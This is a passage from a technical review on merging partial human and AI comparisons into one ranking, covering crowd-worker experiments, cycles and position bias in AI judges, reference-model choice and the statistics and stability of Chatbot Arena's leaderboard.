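*Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to collect, says cross-prompt comparison is possible in practice if each combination of prompt and response has a single score that judges' choices follow. That is most plausible for similar prompts, since changing one word without changing a prompt's meaning probably won't change which responses are good. But the paper warns that scores could vary so abruptly between prompts that learning about one prompt would be little help in predicting scores for another.

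No one seems to have run tests with human annotators yet. In a first test, researchers could ask several people to compare answers to different prompts, repeat some of the questions later, and measure how often people agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. It would be sensible to start with closely related prompts.

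## Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers can also check an order recovered from real judges by asking them questions with known answers, as Shah and colleagues did with people in 2015.

### Crowd workers and five comparison graphs

Shah and colleagues ran three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between pairs of American cities. Each task had 140 workers, who were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned to one of five comparison graphs. The graphs were every pair, an expander, a square grid, a path, and two dense groups joined by one pair. The researchers drew five workers at a time, fitted the Thurstone model to their answers, and measured the squared error of the scores.

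Comparing every pair gave the lowest error and the path gave the highest. Errors for the other layouts were broadly in line with the bounds for their graph shapes. This is useful support for the theory because the workers were free to choose in ways the model does not assume.

However, any worker could judge any circle or photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra links help when specialists have to judge outputs outside their field.

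### Ratings as a substitute for links

A developer who can't get cross-group comparisons might ask overseers to rate the outputs they see and then compare the ratings. Shah and colleagues ran seven tests that indicate how much accuracy this loses. Each test had 100 workers and 10 to 25 items. Randomly chosen workers compared pairs directly, and the others gave each item a number. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was higher, and they counted a tie as half an error.

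| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, from ratings | Median time, direct | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
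| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the figures for those tasks measure how often workers disagreed with one another. Direct comparison did better on six of the seven tasks and was faster on all seven. The difference for circles is large. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, a majority vote of three rating-based judgments would still be wrong about 8% of the time, compared with 6% for one direct comparison.

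Comparisons also outperformed ratings after workers' answers were pooled. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues fitted scores to the answers of five workers and measured how well the resulting order matched the true one, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Comparisons scored 0.55 on distances, 0.51 on piano notes and 0.28 on spelling, while ratings scored 0.09, 0.30 and 0.13. On spelling, the two methods had almost the same squared error in the scores, so ratings can be about as close to the true values on average and still give a worse order. The researchers had to leave out the age task because its comparison graph was disconnected.

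These tests probably understate the error of linking groups through ratings. Each rating-based comparison used two ratings from the same worker, so a worker's overall harshness cancelled out. If a different overseer rates each group, any difference in harshness shifts every comparison between the groups in the same direction. Suppose harshness varies between overseers with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. With one overseer per group, this variation alone gives the estimated gap between the groups a standard error of about 0.7 points, however many outputs each overseer rates. With ten overseers per group, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. Ratings are therefore a reasonable fallback when nobody can compare the groups directly, provided that several people rate each group.

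### Panels of judges on real data

Yu and colleagues also tested their model of consensus, sensitivity and taste on four real datasets: Chatbot Arena, the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, UltraFeedback, and an in-house dataset from earlier work on judges of differing sensitivity. The table shows how often the full model and a pooled Bradley-Terry model predicted comparisons correctly, averaged over 20 runs. Near ties are pairs where each item wins about half the time.

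| Dataset | Held-out choices, full model | Held-out choices, pooled | Closest near ties, full model | Closest near ties, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 68% | 57% |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 74% | 62% |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 61% | 69% | 55% |
| In-house | 62% | 61% | 60% | 57% |

The full model did clearly better on the three public datasets. On the in-house data, the differences were small, and for near ties they were well within the variation between runs. Letting judges differ only in sensitivity hardly helped, as that model stayed within about a point of pooling on both measures. So in these datasets, pooling seems to miss mainly differences in taste.

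A method can predict judges' choices better without producing a better consensus order. If judges split almost evenly on a pair, any single ordering will predict their individual choices little better than a coin toss. The gains on near ties therefore probably come from predicting which judge prefers which item. Those predictions help a developer see who disagrees, but the consensus can't be checked for correctness because these datasets contain no true order.

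Yu and colleagues also added noisy judges and measured how stable each ranking remained. At the highest noise level, the full model's stability score on Chatbot Arena was 0.82, compared with 0.21 for pooling. On the in-house data, the full model's score was only 0.33, slightly below the sensitivity-only model's 0.36.

A harsher test added a source that always favoured one fixed cluster of items and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. The full model's new ranking correlated with its original ranking at 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench, 0.62 on UltraFeedback and −0.33 on the in-house data. The pooled rankings did worse on the public datasets (0.03, −0.11 and −0.26) and equally badly on the in-house data. Modelling the judges separately therefore offers limited protection when a biased source supplies about half the data. This could easily happen if a developer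 adds one cheap AI judge to a small panel of people.

The fitted model can help find influential judges. On Chatbot Arena, the AI judge GLM-4.5-Air had unusually high sensitivity and disagreed unusually strongly with the rest of the panel. Estimating only sensitivity might have made it look like an especially good judge. Yu and colleagues suggest refitting without such judges to get a more stable consensus. They also found signs that some judges favour particular models, but treat favouritism towards a judge's own model family as a hypothesis to check.

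Each language model in the Chatbot Arena analysis appears in many comparisons, but the method would have much less data on an individual output that only one specialist has seen.

### How often AI judges form cycles

Researchers measure how often a single AI judge contradicts itself by having it compare all three pairs among three outputs and counting the cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They compare the result with the 25% rate that coin tosses would produce.

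In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing language models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% of instructions when the three answering models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed cycles on 21 to 23%, close to the rate expected from random choices, whichever models it judged.

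Cycle rates also vary widely among later judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

Part of the problem is position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives another example, from a task in which models chose between moral violations. At one level of severity, Llama 4's choices fitted a complete ranking of seven moral principles when the two situations appeared in one order, but contained a cycle when the order was swapped.

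Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders produced fewer cycles than picking one order at random, but cycles remained even on instructions where position made no difference. Xu and colleagues found that adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt slightly reduced cycles, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing it to declare ties increased them. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompting as limited and proposes filtering cyclic preferences out of the data used to train judges.

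Low average rates can hide problems in individual cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four AI judges compared summaries that eight systems wrote of 30 documents. Each judge compared all 28 pairs of summaries for each document three times. The table shows the results for coherence, one of four criteria. The last column counts the pairs of systems that the judge ranked, by overall win rate, in the opposite order to human raters.

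| Judge | Cyclic trios | Documents with a cycle | System pairs in the wrong order, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 13 |

On its worst document, Mistral Small's preferences formed cycles in 17 of the 56 possible trios of summaries, more than the 14 expected from coin tosses. If a review queue mixed this document's summaries with others, some positions in the queue would therefore be almost meaningless, even though the judge looks good on average.

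A judge whose preferences contain few cycles can still rank outputs incorrectly, for example by always preferring the longer summary. Mistral Small's preferences were free of cycles in about 96% of trios, but its overall ranking agreed with people on barely more than half of the pairs. Removing the cycles did not help much. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest judgments needed to eliminate them, which corrected one pair for Llama, made one more pair wrong for GPT-4o mini and left the number of correct pairs unchanged for the other two judges.

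Whether a judge's rankings are stable between runs is a separate property from whether its comparisons form cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, illustrate this with two extreme judges. One picks a random order for each run and answers every comparison according to it, so it never forms a cycle but its rankings are worthless. The other always gives the same cyclic answers, so its ranking never changes. They also had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models prioritise people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs, so a developer who checked only for cycles would have chosen a judge with less stable rankings.

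Cycle counts may still help identify weak judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) used a fitted model to estimate each judge's reliability and found that judges with lower estimates tended to form more cycles. The correlation was 0.90 on summaries from the same source that Gupta and Kumar used. Because the reliability scores are estimates, this correlation doesn't show that the judges with few cycles agreed best with people.

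Cycles are hard to count when overseers compare only some of the pairs. Pokharel and colleagues show that if the compared pairs are a random share *p* of all pairs, the cycle rate among trios with all three pairs compared is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. But only about *p*³ of trios are fully compared, or one in a thousand if overseers compare a tenth of the pairs. When few comparisons are between groups, nearly all the fully compared trios lie within a single group, so the estimate gives almost no information about the comparisons that link groups.

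### How a common reference changes the ranking

Many benchmarks save a lot of work by comparing every model with one reference model. The comparison graph is then a star, so inconsistency shows up only when someone changes the reference.

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models repeatedly, using each in turn as the reference and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only four models had the same rank every time. On average, 61% of the models kept their position from one ranking to another.

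*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 22 models, 750 prompts and five AI judges. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then compared the ranking each model would have produced as the reference with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Kendall's correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst references, depending on the judge. When all pairs were compared, changing the judge changed the correlation by at most 0.18, so the choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

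The strongest and weakest models made the worst references. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3 ranked first and was the worst reference. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and the results on those prompts can't be used to rank the other models against each other.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also estimated how many prompts a benchmark needs. A prompt helps rank two models only if they get different results against the reference. If one model does better on 55% of those prompts, the benchmark needs 617 of them to detect the difference four times out of five. With o3 as the reference, a typical pair of models gets different results on only 45% of prompts, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts in total. Even with o3 Mini, the most informative reference, it would need about 1,000, and only 750 were available.

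They recommend a reference of middling quality relative to the models being compared. A developer can check candidates with a small trial, since ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references. The same approach should work for choosing a reference output that links groups of transcripts, although a suitable one may be hard to find if the groups barely overlap in quality.

### What comparing every pair repairs

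Comparing every model with every other removes the dependence on a reference and lets inconsistencies on individual prompts average out. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among whole models after averaging over all instructions and both answer orders, though smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time, a difference of about 0.2 logits.

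The gain in agreement with people was modest. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the reported correlations make it possible to work out how many of them each method ordered differently from Chatbot Arena:

| Method | Without correction for length | With correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| One reference model | 35 | 17 |
| Every pair compared | 30 | 13 |

Comparing every pair fixed four or five pairs of models, while correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers fixed 17 or 18. Once the graph is connected, spending money on finding shared biases may therefore improve a ranking more than spending it on extra links.

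The data from Don-Yehiya and colleagues support the same conclusion. Even when the five judges compared every pair, their rankings correlated with the human ranking at only 0.33 to 0.51, so they ordered between a quarter and a third of the pairs differently. For DeepSeek-V3, comparing all pairs gave 0.50, barely better than the average of 0.48 over the 22 references. These 22 models were probably closer in quality than the 20 in the other study, which would make them harder to rank.

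Comparing all pairs of models also requires many comparisons, but fewer can provide most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues tested a tournament that repeatedly matches a new model with opponents of similar estimated strength. It needs about five opponents to place a model among 20, and its agreement with the human ranking was almost the same as with all-pairs comparison.

### Experts who can only confirm or reject one option

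Some oversight tasks don't need comparisons. Yin and colleagues estimate how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. Each of the *K* options belongs to a different expert's field. For each question, they pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that expert's field.

A "yes" reveals the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and the AI system's answer either avoids that option or doesn't. Let *A* be the system's true accuracy and *q* the share of "no" questions on which it avoids the rejected option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Therefore

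$$q = A + (1-A)\left(1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

and solving for *A* gives the estimator

$$\hat A = (K-1)\,\hat q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected option 93.3% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%.

The method depends on choosing the expert at random. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% but the rejected options are always ones the system would never pick. Then *q* and the estimated accuracy are both 100%. If the rejected option instead matches the system's answer whenever the system is wrong, *q* is 80% and the estimate falls to 40%. Normal practice could introduce this kind of bias, because hospitals send cases to the specialists who seem most relevant.

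A "no" also contains less information than a "yes". To match the precision of a given number of known correct answers, a developer needs

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many rejections. That is 3.5 times as many for four options and 80% accuracy, but 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on abstracts of medical papers, classified by type of disease, and on Japanese financial reports, classified by industry. The table gives the estimated accuracy of the AI system in percent, with the average standard deviation within a run.

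| Data | From "yes" answers | From "no" answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

The combined estimate weights each source by its precision. For the medical abstracts, adding the rejections improved precision about as much as 70% more confirmations would have. The rejections added little for the financial reports, which have 16 possible industries. There were 15 times as many rejections as confirmations, but the formula requires more than 60 times as many at this level of accuracy.

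No human experts took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated every "yes" and "no" from the datasets' existing correct answers, so the results confirm the statistics but don't show how well specialists would do. If experts wrongly rejected the correct option even 10% of the time, an accuracy of 80% on four-option questions would appear to be about 73%.

Yin and colleagues also used the same converted labels as a training signal for two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for better ways to organise an AI agent's work. They scored each candidate workflow by how often it avoided the rejected options. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed workflows on difficult science questions, mathematics problems and the medical abstracts, with the best reaching 47% on the science questions and 69% on the medical abstracts. The researchers ran each search with both the raw share *q*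 and the corrected estimate and reported whichever worked better, which may slightly inflate the results. On the science questions, ADAS reached 47% with the raw share but 42% with the correction. The correction can't change which workflow scores highest on a given set of labels, so this difference must come from how the search responded to the numbers or from chance.

This approach avoids having to link groups because "correct" means the same thing in every field. A cardiologist's rejections and an oncologist's rejections count toward one accuracy figure without anyone comparing heart cases with cancer cases. Developers can use the figure to rank AI systems that answered the same questions.

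However, the method doesn't rank individual outputs. If the cardiologist rejects heart disease and the system answered "cancer", its answer may still be wrong. The method also has nothing to estimate when outputs differ in degree, as when A and B rank transcripts by how alarming they look, because no transcript is the correct one. A reviewer with time to read only two transcripts would still need a comparison between the groups.

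## Evidence from public leaderboards and preference datasets

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented large attempt to combine partial judgments into one ranking. Each vote compares two models, and the site uses the votes to rank all of them. Its operators have released code and some of the votes, and outside researchers have examined both. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users, and users had cast over 82 million votes.

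### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site chooses the models regardless of who the visitor is, which avoids the problems of assigning overseers by expertise. But visitors choose their own prompts, so programmers mostly judge programming answers.

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how the site fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes. The fit chooses the scores *r* that maximise

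$$\sum_t \frac{1}{P(x_t, y_t)}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{x_t}-r_{y_t})}}$$

where *x* and *y* are the winner and loser of vote *t*, and *P* is the probability that the site shows that pair. A pair that appears a tenth as often gets ten times the weight per vote. The result is close to what the site would get by showing every pair equally often, so the ranking depends much less on which pairs it favours.

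According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, this weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site sets. That can't be true for pairs that never appear, because they have no votes to weight. Heavy weights on rare pairs also make the scores noisier.

The site then converts the scores to a scale on which a 100-point lead equals 0.58 logits, or a 64% chance of winning. The policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. That many votes give a standard error of about 11 points, according to a formula that Singh and colleagues derive for evenly matched opponents.

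Singh and colleagues also submitted the same vision model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap. If these are 95% intervals, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 15, so chance easily explains it. Models can therefore rank a few places apart without differing in quality.

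### Ranking models and ranking single outputs

The site can rank models because each new prompt adds to the comparisons already collected for them. Individual answers don't accumulate comparisons in this way. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The table shows two comparison graphs for these votes, assuming each vote compares two new responses.

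| | Points are models | Points are responses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 53 | 271,268 |
| Possible pairs | 1,378 | About 37 billion |
| Pairs with at least 30 decisive votes | 981 | 0 |
| Largest component | At least 44 models | 2 responses |

At least 44 of the 53 points must belong to one connected component, because otherwise 981 lines couldn't fit among them. Pairs with fewer votes probably connect the remaining points. Connecting the responses would take at least 135,633 more comparisons.

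A model's leaderboard score is an average over whatever prompts visitors submit, so it doesn't show whether one answer is better than an answer to a different prompt. A review queue of transcripts has the same problem. Instead of ranking individual transcripts, a developer could rank their sources, such as different models or deployments, and review more transcripts from the worst ones. This would identify a bad source but could miss a single alarming transcript from a good one.

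Arena now also ranks AI models using reward models based on users' preferences, a method introduced in July 2026 and described in its *Product Changelog*. The free constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't affect the ranking if every model answers the same prompts.

### Retired models

The operators regularly stop showing older models. Singh and colleagues studied 243 public models, of which the operators listed 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues count 205 as retired without notice because they averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The two groups must overlap, since 47 and 205 add up to more than 243.

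Counting both kinds of retirement, 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models were retired. Among active models, those shown most often from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles in the researchers' samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, compared with 3.3% for the model shown most often from the small company Reka. At those rates, the Reka model's standard error would be about three times as large after the same number of days.

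In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It did not dispute the figure of 205, and it confirmed that the site shows the best models more often. But it disputed the share of data that open models receive, which it put at 40.9%, and said the researchers had claimed 8.8%. Most of this difference comes from whether "open" includes open-weight models. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together.

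According to the 2026 policy, a public list records every model retired from battles, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* directs readers to updates on GitHub. But the grounds for retirement have broadened. An earlier rule allowed retirement after 3,000 votes if a series had two newer models or if several providers offered better models at the same or a lower price. The current policy sets no minimum number of votes, and one newer model in the series can be enough. It also sets no minimum rate for showing the models that remain.

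Singh and colleagues produced a disconnected comparison graph only in simulation. They wrote that retiring models could have the same effect on the site, but did not show that the real graph had ever become disconnected. LMArena's reply did not discuss connectivity.

A split seems unlikely as long as old votes stay in the fit, because retiring a model then removes no links from the graph. For the graph to split, a whole generation of models would have to leave before any of its successors arrived. Deleting votes is riskier, because a retired model cannot replace the links it loses, although popular models quickly gain new ones. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

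Changes in what visitors ask are probably a more serious problem. In the votes Singh and colleagues examined, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model retired in 2023 has almost no votes on the newer mix of prompts, and their simulation of a changing mix showed that this gap can reorder even the models that remain. It is unclear how much this has affected the real ranking. Since the released votes include language tags, researchers could fit a separate ranking for each language and check whether the old models' positions change.

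Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. These battles have longer and harder prompts. Their votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. This correction is possible because the models that benefit from each bias vary from battle to battle.

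### Votes between similar models

A single score per model also predicts some results inaccurately. In a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B. Scores based on the two models' results against other opponents predict 60.3%.

Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect by adding a multiplier *k* to the Bradley-Terry model:

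$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(r_i - r_j)$$

They set *k* to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related pairs, leaving out ties.

| Relation between the models | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

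A likely explanation is that a voter's random reactions to two similar models are correlated and partly cancel. An old example in choice theory describes a listener comparing two recordings of the same piece of music. Because the recordings differ only in a few details, the listener picks the better one more reliably than if it were compared with a different piece, where taste matters more. If reactions to unrelated models are independent, a correlation of 0.47 between reactions to two versions would produce the multiplier of 1.37.

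The size of the effect for versions of the same model depends on how the analysis treats ties. These versions tie in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and including all ties reduces the multiplier for versions to 1.21. Otherwise the results held up well, including when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week.

Correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average, and no model moved more than three places. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the scores.

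Fragmented data may lack this protection, because overseers often compare several drafts from one model but rarely compare drafts from different models. Suppose the *a*s in the running example are drafts from one model, the *b*s are drafts from another, and the multiplier of 1.37 applies within each trio. A measured gap of one logit within a trio then corresponds to a real gap of 0.73. If a2 is still 1.5 logits above b2, then a3 is 0.77 above b2 and b1 is 0.73 above b2. This puts a3 just ahead of b1, whereas the original calculation put b1 half a logit ahead.

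The effect may not apply to single outputs. Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose among three answers, and replaced an unrelated third answer with one from a close relative of one of the other two models. The new answer took votes mostly from the related model's answer. This shifted the log-odds between the other two answers by 0.10 across 200 pooled prompts, but by only 0.03 within prompts, which is compatible with no effect. Part of the pooled effect may therefore arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts. In human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone.

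### How few votes can change the order

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest changes to the votes that would alter a ranking. They estimated the influence of each vote on the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes first, and refitted the scores to confirm the result. The table shows how many votes they had to change to put a different model in first place.

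| Dataset | Votes | Reversed votes needed | Dropped votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 3 | 5 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 |

The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. With 64 models, the average model took part in about 1,800 votes. For two such models, reversing three votes between them changes the gap by about 0.013 logits, while the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, so the original votes had not established which model was better.

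Confidence intervals reveal such near-ties. Reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 reversals to move the lower model above the other with no overlap between their intervals. The rest of the order was fairly stable. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and random changes had almost no effect.

The danger is greater when someone can choose which votes to change. Reversing 12 votes is easy for an attacker with several accounts, and a single biased overseer could have the same effect by accident in a small dataset.

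Removing a whole model had broader effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the other 63 models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Across the datasets, a model's connectivity was the best predictor of its influence. They relate the deletion to the retirement of models, but the site keeps a retired model's old votes and only stops collecting new ones. Their test is closer to a developer discarding every comparison with a widely used reference output after discovering that it was faulty.

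Influence estimates can also help a developer decide which comparisons to collect next. Adding 25 well-chosen comparisons reduced a measure of total uncertainty in the Chatbot Arena scores by about 1%, while random additions slightly increased it. The researchers assigned the outcomes of the added comparisons from the existing scores, so real votes might help less.

### Leaderboards that represent several groups

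Even a precise ranking can leave a large group of users without a model they like. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In another, users have ten different rankings, each with one of *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. Both populations produce the same results for every pair, so the Bradley-Terry model returns the order *a* to *f* for both. The top three models include every user's favourite in the second population, but they are the three that 40% of users in the first population like least.

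Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition they call local stability. A ranking meets it if, for every *k* and every model outside the top *k*, at most a fraction 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything in the top *k*. The ranking from *a* to *f* fails in the first population because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three, and the limit for *k* = 3 is one third.

The method builds a ranking in stages, focusing more on users whom the models chosen so far represent poorly. It needs a number of comparisons from each user roughly proportional to *k*, because a single comparison can't show whether someone prefers a model outside the top group to every model in it.

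In the best case, the mathematical guarantee limits the share of users who prefer a model outside a list of *k* models to about 64/*k*, so it sets no limit unless the list has more than 64 models. The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and created artificial users whose rankings varied around the Bradley-Terry order for each of 20 types of prompt. When users interested in the same type of prompt differed little from one another, the standard ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. The new rankings passed at every length.

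The simulated users always gave consistent answers, and their disagreements came from prompt categories rather than recorded individual preferences. The method also chooses its questions as it goes, so it can't use votes a site has already collected. A developer could still apply the idea to a review queue, for example to ensure that the first ten transcripts include the main concern of any large group of specialists.

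### What published datasets reveal about overlap

Pooling fragmented judgments safely requires knowing who judged what. The public Arena releases provide part of this information:

- **Overseers per pair:** One visitor judges each pair of responses.
- **Overlap:** Visitors judge many of the same models, but not the same responses.
- **Identities:** Bakshi and colleagues could resample the 2023–24 log by voter, so it must show which votes came from the same person. The ranking doesn't need this information, and the basic example for LMArena's ranking software loads only the two model names and the winner.
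- **Comparisons across prompts:** There are none, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt.

When each pair of responses gets only one vote, nobody can measure how often two people would disagree. If a reward model predicts 70% of held-out votes correctly, the other 30% could be the model's mistakes or cases where voters would have disagreed. Only a second vote on some of the same pairs could separate these explanations.

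Repeated prompts might have helped a little, by showing whether different people prefer the same model on the same prompt. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that Chatbot Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicate prompts reduced the total by about 20%, so several visitors had asked the same questions. But the data that Chatbot Arena shares with model providers exclude such duplicates. Even with the duplicates, a repeated prompt wouldn't link one visitor's responses to another's, because models usually write a new answer each time.

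Arena shares only a fraction of its data, according to its current policy, and Singh and colleagues found that the public releases leave out battles with unreleased models. Outsiders can therefore check whether the released comparison graph is connected, but not whether the full graph is.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, has more overlap within each prompt. Bakshi and colleagues used ratings from 1,396 people who each saw two to four responses on one screen. The responses came from 21 models in total. Four ratings on one screen imply six comparisons by the same person, so each screen connects up to four responses instead of two. Ratings could link responses on different screens only if people rated equally harshly.

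The ratings also contain evidence of shared errors. After adjustment, the correlation between ratings on the same screen was 0.50 for versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models. A developer who treats two ratings of similar answers as independent would therefore overestimate how much information they provide.

Many preference datasets keep only a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. A developer can still build the comparison graph and count its components by using the text to identify responses that appear in more than one comparison. But the developer can't model differences between overseers, because these datasets don't record who judged which pairs.
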